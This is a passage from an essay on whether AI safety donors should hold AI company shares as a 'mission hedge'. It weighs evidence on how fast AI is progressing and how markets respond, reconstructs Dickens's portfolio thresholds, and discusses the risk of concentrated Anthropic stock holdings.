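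A different measure shows a much sharper break in 2026. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analyzed the pretraining loss of 13 OpenAI models. This is the models' error in predicting a fixed sample of the company's own code, before the later stages of training. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. But gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argued that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied the accumulated research all at once. If so, the break is mostly a one-off catch-up.

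Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two indexes of overall capability don't show the same break. METR tentatively explains this by differences in how well models use longer outputs. Loss also leaves out part of what makes models better. Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) explains that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to solve problems and write code. Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. A donor who tracked loss would have missed that improvement and then seen a huge surprise in 2026. The size of the surprise depends on the measure, which is close to Gwern's objection.

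Even people with inside access are unsure how fast AI is now moving. METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic in October 2026. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR's main estimate was that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. A measure that used to grow by 20% a year would now grow by 26% to 60%. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Most investors haven't seen the redacted evidence, so share prices may not reflect it yet.

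The best evidence that AI progress was surprising comes from comparing forecasts with what happened. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, did this for 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, and the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it. So progress surprised most people, but this comparison doesn't establish whether it surprised the investors who set share prices.

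### Forecasts that moved by years

The Metaculus question Dickens used now asks about "weakly general" AI. In 2022, its median forecast was about 22 years away, in 2044. By 2023, the forecast was January 2026, according to The Decoder. In late October 2025, the forecast on Anthony's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) was October 2027. By mid-2026, the Metaculus forecast was September 2027, with half the probability between September 2026 and November 2029.

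The forecast on the stricter question, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), has moved both earlier and later. The two forecasts from early 2026 come from copies kept by the Longterm Wiki.

| Date of forecast | Median date for general AI | Years left |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | April 2030 | 5.1 |
| Late October 2025 | June 2033 | 7.6 |
| Late February 2026 | April 2033 | 7.1 |
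| Mid-March 2026 | September 2032 | 6.5 |
| Mid-2026 | November 2030 | 4.4 |

Some of the change in the years left is just time passing. If the October 2025 forecast had held, about 7.0 years would have remained in mid-2026 instead of 4.4. On Dickens's measure, the rate of progress was 23% a year instead of the expected 14%, a surprise of about 8 percentage points in eight months. But the inverse of the time left was 59% higher than expected. His range for volatility still looks reasonable if the surprise is counted as 8 percentage points. If it is counted as 59%, the range is far too low, and the case for hedging is stronger than his main model suggests.

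But these forecasts are noisy. The stricter question requires a single system that can pass a demanding Turing test, do well on tests of knowledge and control robots, so its forecast date can move because people change their minds about robots. It's hard to believe that AI's real prospects worsened by three years during 2025 and then recovered most of that by mid-2026.

### What markets do when a new model comes out

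Economists have tried to measure how asset prices respond to AI news over days and weeks, which gives them more events than Dickens's yearly data. Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, studied US government bonds before and after 30 major model releases by Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Long-term yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls came mainly around the 17 releases where Metaculus forecasters predicted that general AI would arrive sooner than they had previously thought. With windows of 15 trading days on each side of a release, and after a correction for testing many bonds at once, the result was significant at the 5% level on one test and at the 10% level on another. It was not significant with 30-day windows.

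Simple theory predicts that yields should rise instead, because people who expect AI to make them much richer, or to kill them, have less reason to save. Andrews and Farboodi couldn't settle why yields fell. Bond prices rise when yields fall, and a fall of 0.1 percentage points adds about 2% to the price of a 20-year bond that makes a single payment at the end. Dickens's global market portfolio already includes bonds, so it may be a slightly better hedge than he assumed when he set its correlation with AI progress at zero.

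*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) added open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, bringing the total to 47 releases. Yields on 30-year bonds fell by 0.13 to 0.18 percentage points after closed releases but rose by 0.11 to 0.15 points after open ones. With both types combined, the effect was about zero. There was also no meaningful difference between releases that moved the Metaculus forecast earlier and those that moved it later.

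The evidence on shares, which a mission hedger would buy, is weaker. Björkegren found hints that American technology shares did worse around open releases than around closed ones, but the results were too noisy to be sure. Chou, Chen and He, in *OpenAI's technological announcements*, found that Taiwanese AI shares beat those of similar firms around OpenAI's announcements and that the gap grew over longer periods, which is what a hedger wants. But when the Chinese startup DeepSeek revealed a cheap model that seemed to rival those of OpenAI and Meta, the chipmaker Nvidia lost a record $589 billion of market value in a day, as Reinicke recalled in *Nvidia's rally shows DeepSeek fears were unfounded a year later*. Nvidia's shares later recovered, but one of the most obvious hedges had at first crashed on good news about AI.

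### When the shares fall in the wrong future

Even a strong correlation between shares and AI progress might not help donors. A 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Does EA's funding base have the wrong correlation structure?*, argues that donors need money most if AGI goes badly, and that AI shares would probably crash in the same futures. Donors who hold a lot of AI shares would then have much more money if AI goes smoothly than if it goes badly.

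Dickens's function can't represent this, because in it the value of a dollar depends only on the donor's wealth and the speed of AI. Roth Tran's covariance can, since it compares the return on the shares with the good a dollar does, whatever the reason. Here is an example with invented numbers:

| Future | Probability | Return on AI shares | Good done by a dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI disappoints | 40% | −40% | 1 |
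| AI is fast and goes smoothly | 40% | +60% | 1.5 |
| AI is fast and goes badly | 20% | −40% | 3 |

The shares are a bad hedge even though they track AI progress. They earn nothing on average, returning an average of 27% if AI is fast and −40% if it disappoints. But they lose money in the bad future, where a dollar does the most good. Multiplying each return by its probability and by the good a dollar does gives −0.16 + 0.36 − 0.24 = −0.04. The total would be zero if a dollar did 2.5 units of good in the bad future instead of 3.

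The post also gives the counterargument that if AI shares crash, the most likely reason is that AI turned out to matter less than people expected. In the example, cutting the chance of the bad future to 10% and splitting the rest equally between the other two makes the covariance positive again. The author replies by pointing to the technical evidence, presumably that AI keeps improving quickly. That makes the disappointing future less likely, but it doesn't show that shares would fall in the dangerous one. They might keep rising until shortly before a disaster, and a donor who sold along the way would then have the money in time to spend it.

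## Why the diversified portfolio usually wins, and what would reverse it

Dickens's result depends mostly on what the donor would buy instead of AI shares. Hedging lost to the factor portfolio at every volatility and correlation he thought plausible, but it sometimes beat the global market portfolio. At 20% volatility in AI progress, AI shares were a better buy than the global market portfolio once their correlation with progress reached 0.25. At 15% volatility they needed a correlation of 0.3, and at 10% they needed 0.5, the highest he thought plausible. Below 10%, no plausible correlation was high enough. An obvious hedge has a correlation of about 0.2, which is too low in all of these cases.

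Borrowing explains most of the diversified portfolio's advantage. The global market portfolio returns 5% a year with a volatility of 9%, and AI shares return 7% with a volatility of 25%. Dickens compares them at equal risk, so his donor borrows at 2% interest to raise the volatility of either investment to 30%. The donor then holds $3.33 of the global market portfolio, or $1.20 of AI shares, for each dollar of their own money. After interest, the global market portfolio returns 12% and AI shares return 8%. Dickens puts the factor portfolio's return at 19%.

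### Rebuilding the thresholds

Dickens listed his inputs and results and left the arithmetic to a computer program. A short formula reproduces most of the results. This is a reconstruction and may differ from what his program does. The value of putting the next dollar into an asset is

return − γ × (covariance with current holdings) + (covariance with AI progress)

The donor's current holdings are half MVO asset and half legacy asset, and γ is 2. Since everything has a volatility of 30%, the covariance between any two assets is their correlation times 9% (0.3 × 0.3).

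The MVO asset, here the global market portfolio, has a correlation of 1 with itself and 0.6 with the legacy asset, for an average of 0.8. Its covariance with the holdings is 7.2%. Doubling that gives a penalty of 14.4 points, so its score is 12 − 14.4 = −2.4.

AI shares have a correlation of 0.6 with the MVO asset and 0.7 with the legacy asset, or 0.65 on average. Their penalty is 11.7 points and their score is 8 − 11.7 = −3.7.

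The global market portfolio has no correlation with AI progress, so its score stays at −2.4. AI shares have to make up a 1.3-point gap through their correlation with progress, which adds correlation × AI volatility × 30% to their score.

| Volatility of AI progress | Correlation needed, according to Dickens | Correlation needed in the reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | none plausible | 0.87 |
| 10% | 0.5 | 0.43 |
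| 15% | 0.3 | 0.29 |
| 20% | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| 51% | 0.4 | 0.08 |

*Against the global market portfolio. Dickens seems to have tested correlations in steps, so his figures should be slightly higher.*

The reconstruction fits Dickens's four main results. It would not fit them with γ at 1.5, the value in his list of inputs, because hedging would then require a correlation of 0.33 at 20% volatility and 0.66 at 10%. He probably ran the model with the value of 2 that his appendix defends. The reconstruction doesn't fit the last row, where he tested 51% because it was his highest estimate of volatility. There is no obvious reason why hedging should need a higher correlation there than at 15%.

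The hedge trails the factor portfolio by 8.3 points. Even a volatility of 20% and a correlation of 0.5 would add only 3 points to the hedge's score. They would also lower the factor portfolio's score by 0.6 points, because it tends to do slightly worse when AI progresses quickly.

Both scores in the main example are negative because this donor is taking too much risk for a γ of 2. Repaying debt would save 2% interest with no risk, which beats either investment. Dickens rules this out by fixing the target volatility at 30%.

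Dickens's thresholds fit only if the diversified half of the donor's holdings already has a volatility of 30%. That is in tension with his explanation of the result, which is that most donors borrow too little and so benefit a lot from adding leverage. If the diversified half is unleveraged, with a volatility of 9%, the MVO asset scores 3.9 and AI shares score 0.1. The hedge then needs a correlation of 0.64 at 20% volatility, well above his ceiling. So if donors borrow as little as Dickens says, his case against hedging is stronger than his thresholds suggest.

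### Why the hedge pays so little

Dickens compares mission hedging with a bakery that hedges the price of wheat. If the bakery has a 10% profit margin and wheat is its only cost, a 5% rise in the price cuts its profit by about half. Wheat futures also track the price of wheat almost perfectly. Hedging helps an AI safety donor less, because under the linear rule 5% more AI progress makes a dollar only 5% more valuable, and the shares track progress loosely.

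He also argues that a leveraged market portfolio would probably beat the hedge even in the fast futures the donor is worried about, but his own inputs mostly suggest otherwise. In a year when AI progress is one standard deviation faster than expected, AI shares would return 14% on average with a correlation of 0.2, and 23% with a correlation of 0.5. The global market portfolio would return 12% and the factor portfolio 16%. The hedge usually wins in fast years, but it does correspondingly badly in slow ones, and a dollar is worth only about 20% more in the fast year even at the highest of his main volatility estimates.

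### Donors who cannot borrow

Dickens thought that donors with strict limits on borrowing should probably hedge with their next dollar. An appendix to the same essay seems to contradict this. With no limit on borrowing, the ideal portfolio has 296% to 538% of the donor's wealth in the MVO asset and 5% to 24% in the hedge. If total investments are capped at twice the donor's wealth, it has 200% in the MVO asset and nothing in the hedge, even with the inputs most favorable to hedging.

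The two results involve different hedges. In the appendix's simple two-asset model, the hedge earns nothing on average, so every dollar in it gives up the MVO asset's return. In the main essay, the hedge is AI shares, which return 7%, while the unleveraged global market portfolio returns 5%, so a donor who can't borrow raises their expected return by buying the hedge.

Much of the attraction of AI shares over the global market portfolio is that they are stocks, while the portfolio is partly bonds. Dickens notes that a global stock index would probably return about as much as AI shares, and it would be less risky.

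The advice also requires a donor who is fairly willing to take risks. At a γ of 2 and without borrowing, the global market portfolio scores 2.6 in the reconstruction and AI shares score 0.4. The hedge needs a correlation of 0.43 at 20% volatility to close that gap. At a γ of 1 the gap almost disappears, so nearly any positive correlation is enough.

Dickens doubted that limits on borrowing constrain most of the money. Wealthy donors can usually borrow, and others can buy funds that borrow for them. But this much leverage can be frightening. He estimated that a well-diversified portfolio with 30% volatility would have lost about 85% of its value in the Great Depression and about 70% in 2008. A charity that depended on such a donor might not survive long enough to benefit from the higher average return.

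### AI shares that beat the market

In a comment on Dickens's essay, Linch Zhang pointed out that people who recommend AI shares often confuse the case for mission hedging with the claim that effective altruists know something about AI that the market doesn't. Dickens agreed that he had addressed only mission hedging.

His model gives an idea of how large the market's mistake would have to be. With a volatility of 10% and a correlation of 0.2, AI shares have to beat the stock market by only 1 percentage point a year to be a better buy than the global market portfolio. To be a better buy than the factor portfolio, they have to beat the stock market by 10 points with those inputs, or by 3 points with inputs that favor hedging. (The reconstruction matches these figures only roughly, giving about 0.6, 6 and 4 points.) A donor therefore needs only a little optimism about AI profits to prefer AI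 shares to the global market portfolio.

In the comments, Dickens sketched how he might act on such a belief. He supposed a 35% chance that publicly traded companies would drive a gradual takeoff (the transition to transformative AI) that left donors time to spend most of the profits. He then averaged the best portfolio for that future with the best one for all others. The resulting portfolio had only about 1 percentage point more in the largest technology companies than the market does.

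AI shares could also earn less than the market if other investors are already using them as a hedge. *Hedging the Singularity* (2026), by the Federal Reserve economist Andrew Chen, models this. AI agents wrote almost all of the paper from his outline. In the model, households fear that a sudden leap in AI will cost them their income. They can't buy the private companies that would benefit, so they buy listed AI shares instead, which raises the price of those shares and lowers their expected return.

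In one of the paper's examples, such a leap has a 1% chance each year and would cut the typical household's consumption by 25%. AI shares then sell for 26.5 times their yearly dividends and other shares for 13.3 times. By these figures, AI shares return 5.8% in a year without a leap, while other shares return 9.7%. Even counting the profits from a leap, AI shares earn at least 1.7 points less on average. Lowering the hedge's return in the reconstruction by that much raises the gap from 1.3 points to 3.3, and the correlation needed at 20% volatility from 0.22 to 0.56.

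Chen's numbers illustrate a mechanism but don't measure how much of the actual price of AI shares is an insurance premium. The mechanism is a problem for mission hedgers in particular, because protection against fast AI should cost more as it becomes more obvious that AI shares provide it.

### A jump in volatility

AI progress might become much harder to predict shortly before transformative AI. Dickens thought this could make hedging worthwhile, since two of his three volatility estimates came from past data. In the reconstruction, a hedge with a correlation of 0.2 beats the global market portfolio once volatility passes 22%, only slightly above his range.

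But Dickens put a 70% chance on a fast takeoff, which would leave donors little time to sell the shares and pay for research. And when he tested a volatility of 51%, hedging beat the factor portfolio only at a correlation of 0.7. A jump in volatility would therefore strengthen the case for hedging if the alternative is the global market portfolio, but on his figures it would make little difference to donors who can get the returns he expects from a factor portfolio.

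### The harm of funding AI companies

Buying AI shares may help AI companies grow, which most of these donors don't want. Dickens left this out of the model. He cited one analysis that found divestment works somewhat well, and an unpublished calculation by Jonathan Harris that found a positive but negligible effect.

*When to diversify?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates both sides of this trade-off. It puts the benefit of AI shares to an AI safety donor at about 1% a year (range 0.4% to 3%), on top of their ordinary return. This "mission-correlated return" is a version of Roth Tran's covariance term. Dickens's formula gives nearly the same figure, 1.1%, with a correlation of 0.3, an AI volatility of 15% and a share volatility of 25%. The essay based its estimate on his research, so the agreement isn't independent evidence.

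To estimate the harm from investing in AI companies, the essay cites a figure from Harris's Total Portfolio Project that each dollar invested in an average listed American company makes the company about 3 cents bigger. The effect is smaller for the largest companies. A donor who buys $1 million of AI shares would therefore add at most about $30,000 to the companies' size, while the hedging benefit is worth about $10,000 a year. After three years the benefit would also total about $30,000, so the harm would cancel it only if each dollar added to an AI company's size did as much damage as a dollar of safety spending did good. That seems unlikely for a large public company, but more plausible for a young one that is struggling to raise money.

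Owning the shares could also affect the donor's judgment. Someone whose future donations depend on AI profits has a reason to play down the risks and to oppose a pause in development. Putting the shares in a charitable fund removes the personal gain, but the donor still has more to give away if the companies do well.

### Starting from Anthropic shares

*When to diversify?* also considers a group of donors with 30% of their combined wealth in one very risky company. It estimates that buying more of that company has a mission-correlated return of about −10% a year, with a range of −24% to −2%, because the company pays out when the other donors are already rich. By these estimates, the loss is about ten times the benefit of hedging AI progress.

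Many AI safety donors are now in roughly this position. In 2022, Dickens assumed a correlation of 0.7 between donors' legacy assets and AI shares. Anthropic stock is itself an AI share, so 0.9 is a more reasonable guess for donors who hold a lot of it. Changing only the correlation raises the gap from 1.3 points to 3.1.

| Donor's current holdings | Score of MVO asset | Score of AI shares, before the link with AI progress | Correlation needed at 20% volatility |
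|---|---|---|---|
| Dickens's donor in 2022 | −2.4 | −3.7 | 0.22 |
| Legacy asset is Anthropic stock | −2.4 | −5.5 | 0.52 |
| Anthropic stock is 80% of holdings | −0.2 | −7.1 | above 1 |

*Reconstruction, with the global market portfolio as the MVO asset and a γ of 2.*

In the middle row, hedging needs a correlation just above Dickens's ceiling, and in the last row no correlation would be enough. These donors already have a bigger bet on AI than a mission hedger would choose. If they still want to own AI shares, a basket is better than Anthropic alone, because the legacy asset scores only −7.4 in the middle row, before counting its own correlation with AI progress.

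Jack Lewars (2026), in *Donors are holding AI wealth at enormous risk*, urges donors to diversify. He advises people who give away up to nine figures a year, and he thinks many of them take risks in the wrong place, keeping their money in a single company's stock and then giving it only to the safest charities. When Anthropic let its staff sell some shares in April 2026, so many kept theirs that buyers couldn't get as many as they wanted. Those who held on gained when the company's value then rose to $965 billion. But in July, semiconductor and AI hardware shares lost more than $1 trillion in value.

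Lewars also cites Hendrik Bessembinder's study of about 26,000 American stocks since 1926. Most earned less over their lifetimes than one-month government bills, the most common outcome was a total loss, and 4% of companies accounted for all of the market's net gain. Anthropic may well be in that 4%, but a donor can't know that in advance.

Lewars expects a donated dollar to be worth the most just after AI valuations crash, because most of the movement's funding would crash with them. He is clearly right for donors to global health, but for AI safety donors it depends on whether the danger from AI has receded too. It may not have, since rising interest rates or slower adoption than investors hoped for can lower share prices while the technology keeps improving.

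Lock-up periods and company rules restrict when staff can sell. Lewars also concedes that diversifying may mean less money for charity if the stock keeps rising. A donor who is very optimistic about AI could reasonably refuse to diversify. If AI companies grew from 4% of the world's wealth to 60% in ten years, the average holding in them would outgrow the world's wealth by about 31% a year, enough to outweigh every other number in the model. But this would be a bet on profits, and it wouldn't justify keeping most of the money in one company.

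Dickens was only moderately confident in 2022. He gave a 70% chance that AI safety donors should not mission-hedge with their next dollar, and a 60% chance that they should not hold extra AI shares for any reason. He also gave a 20% chance that he had missed something critical, and a 10% chance that it would favor hedging. He was 90% confident that his secondary inputs, taken together, made hedging look better than it should. He is still working on the related question of when to give, and wrote in his newsletter, Philosophical Multicore, in October 2026 that he had been looking for a good model for eight years.
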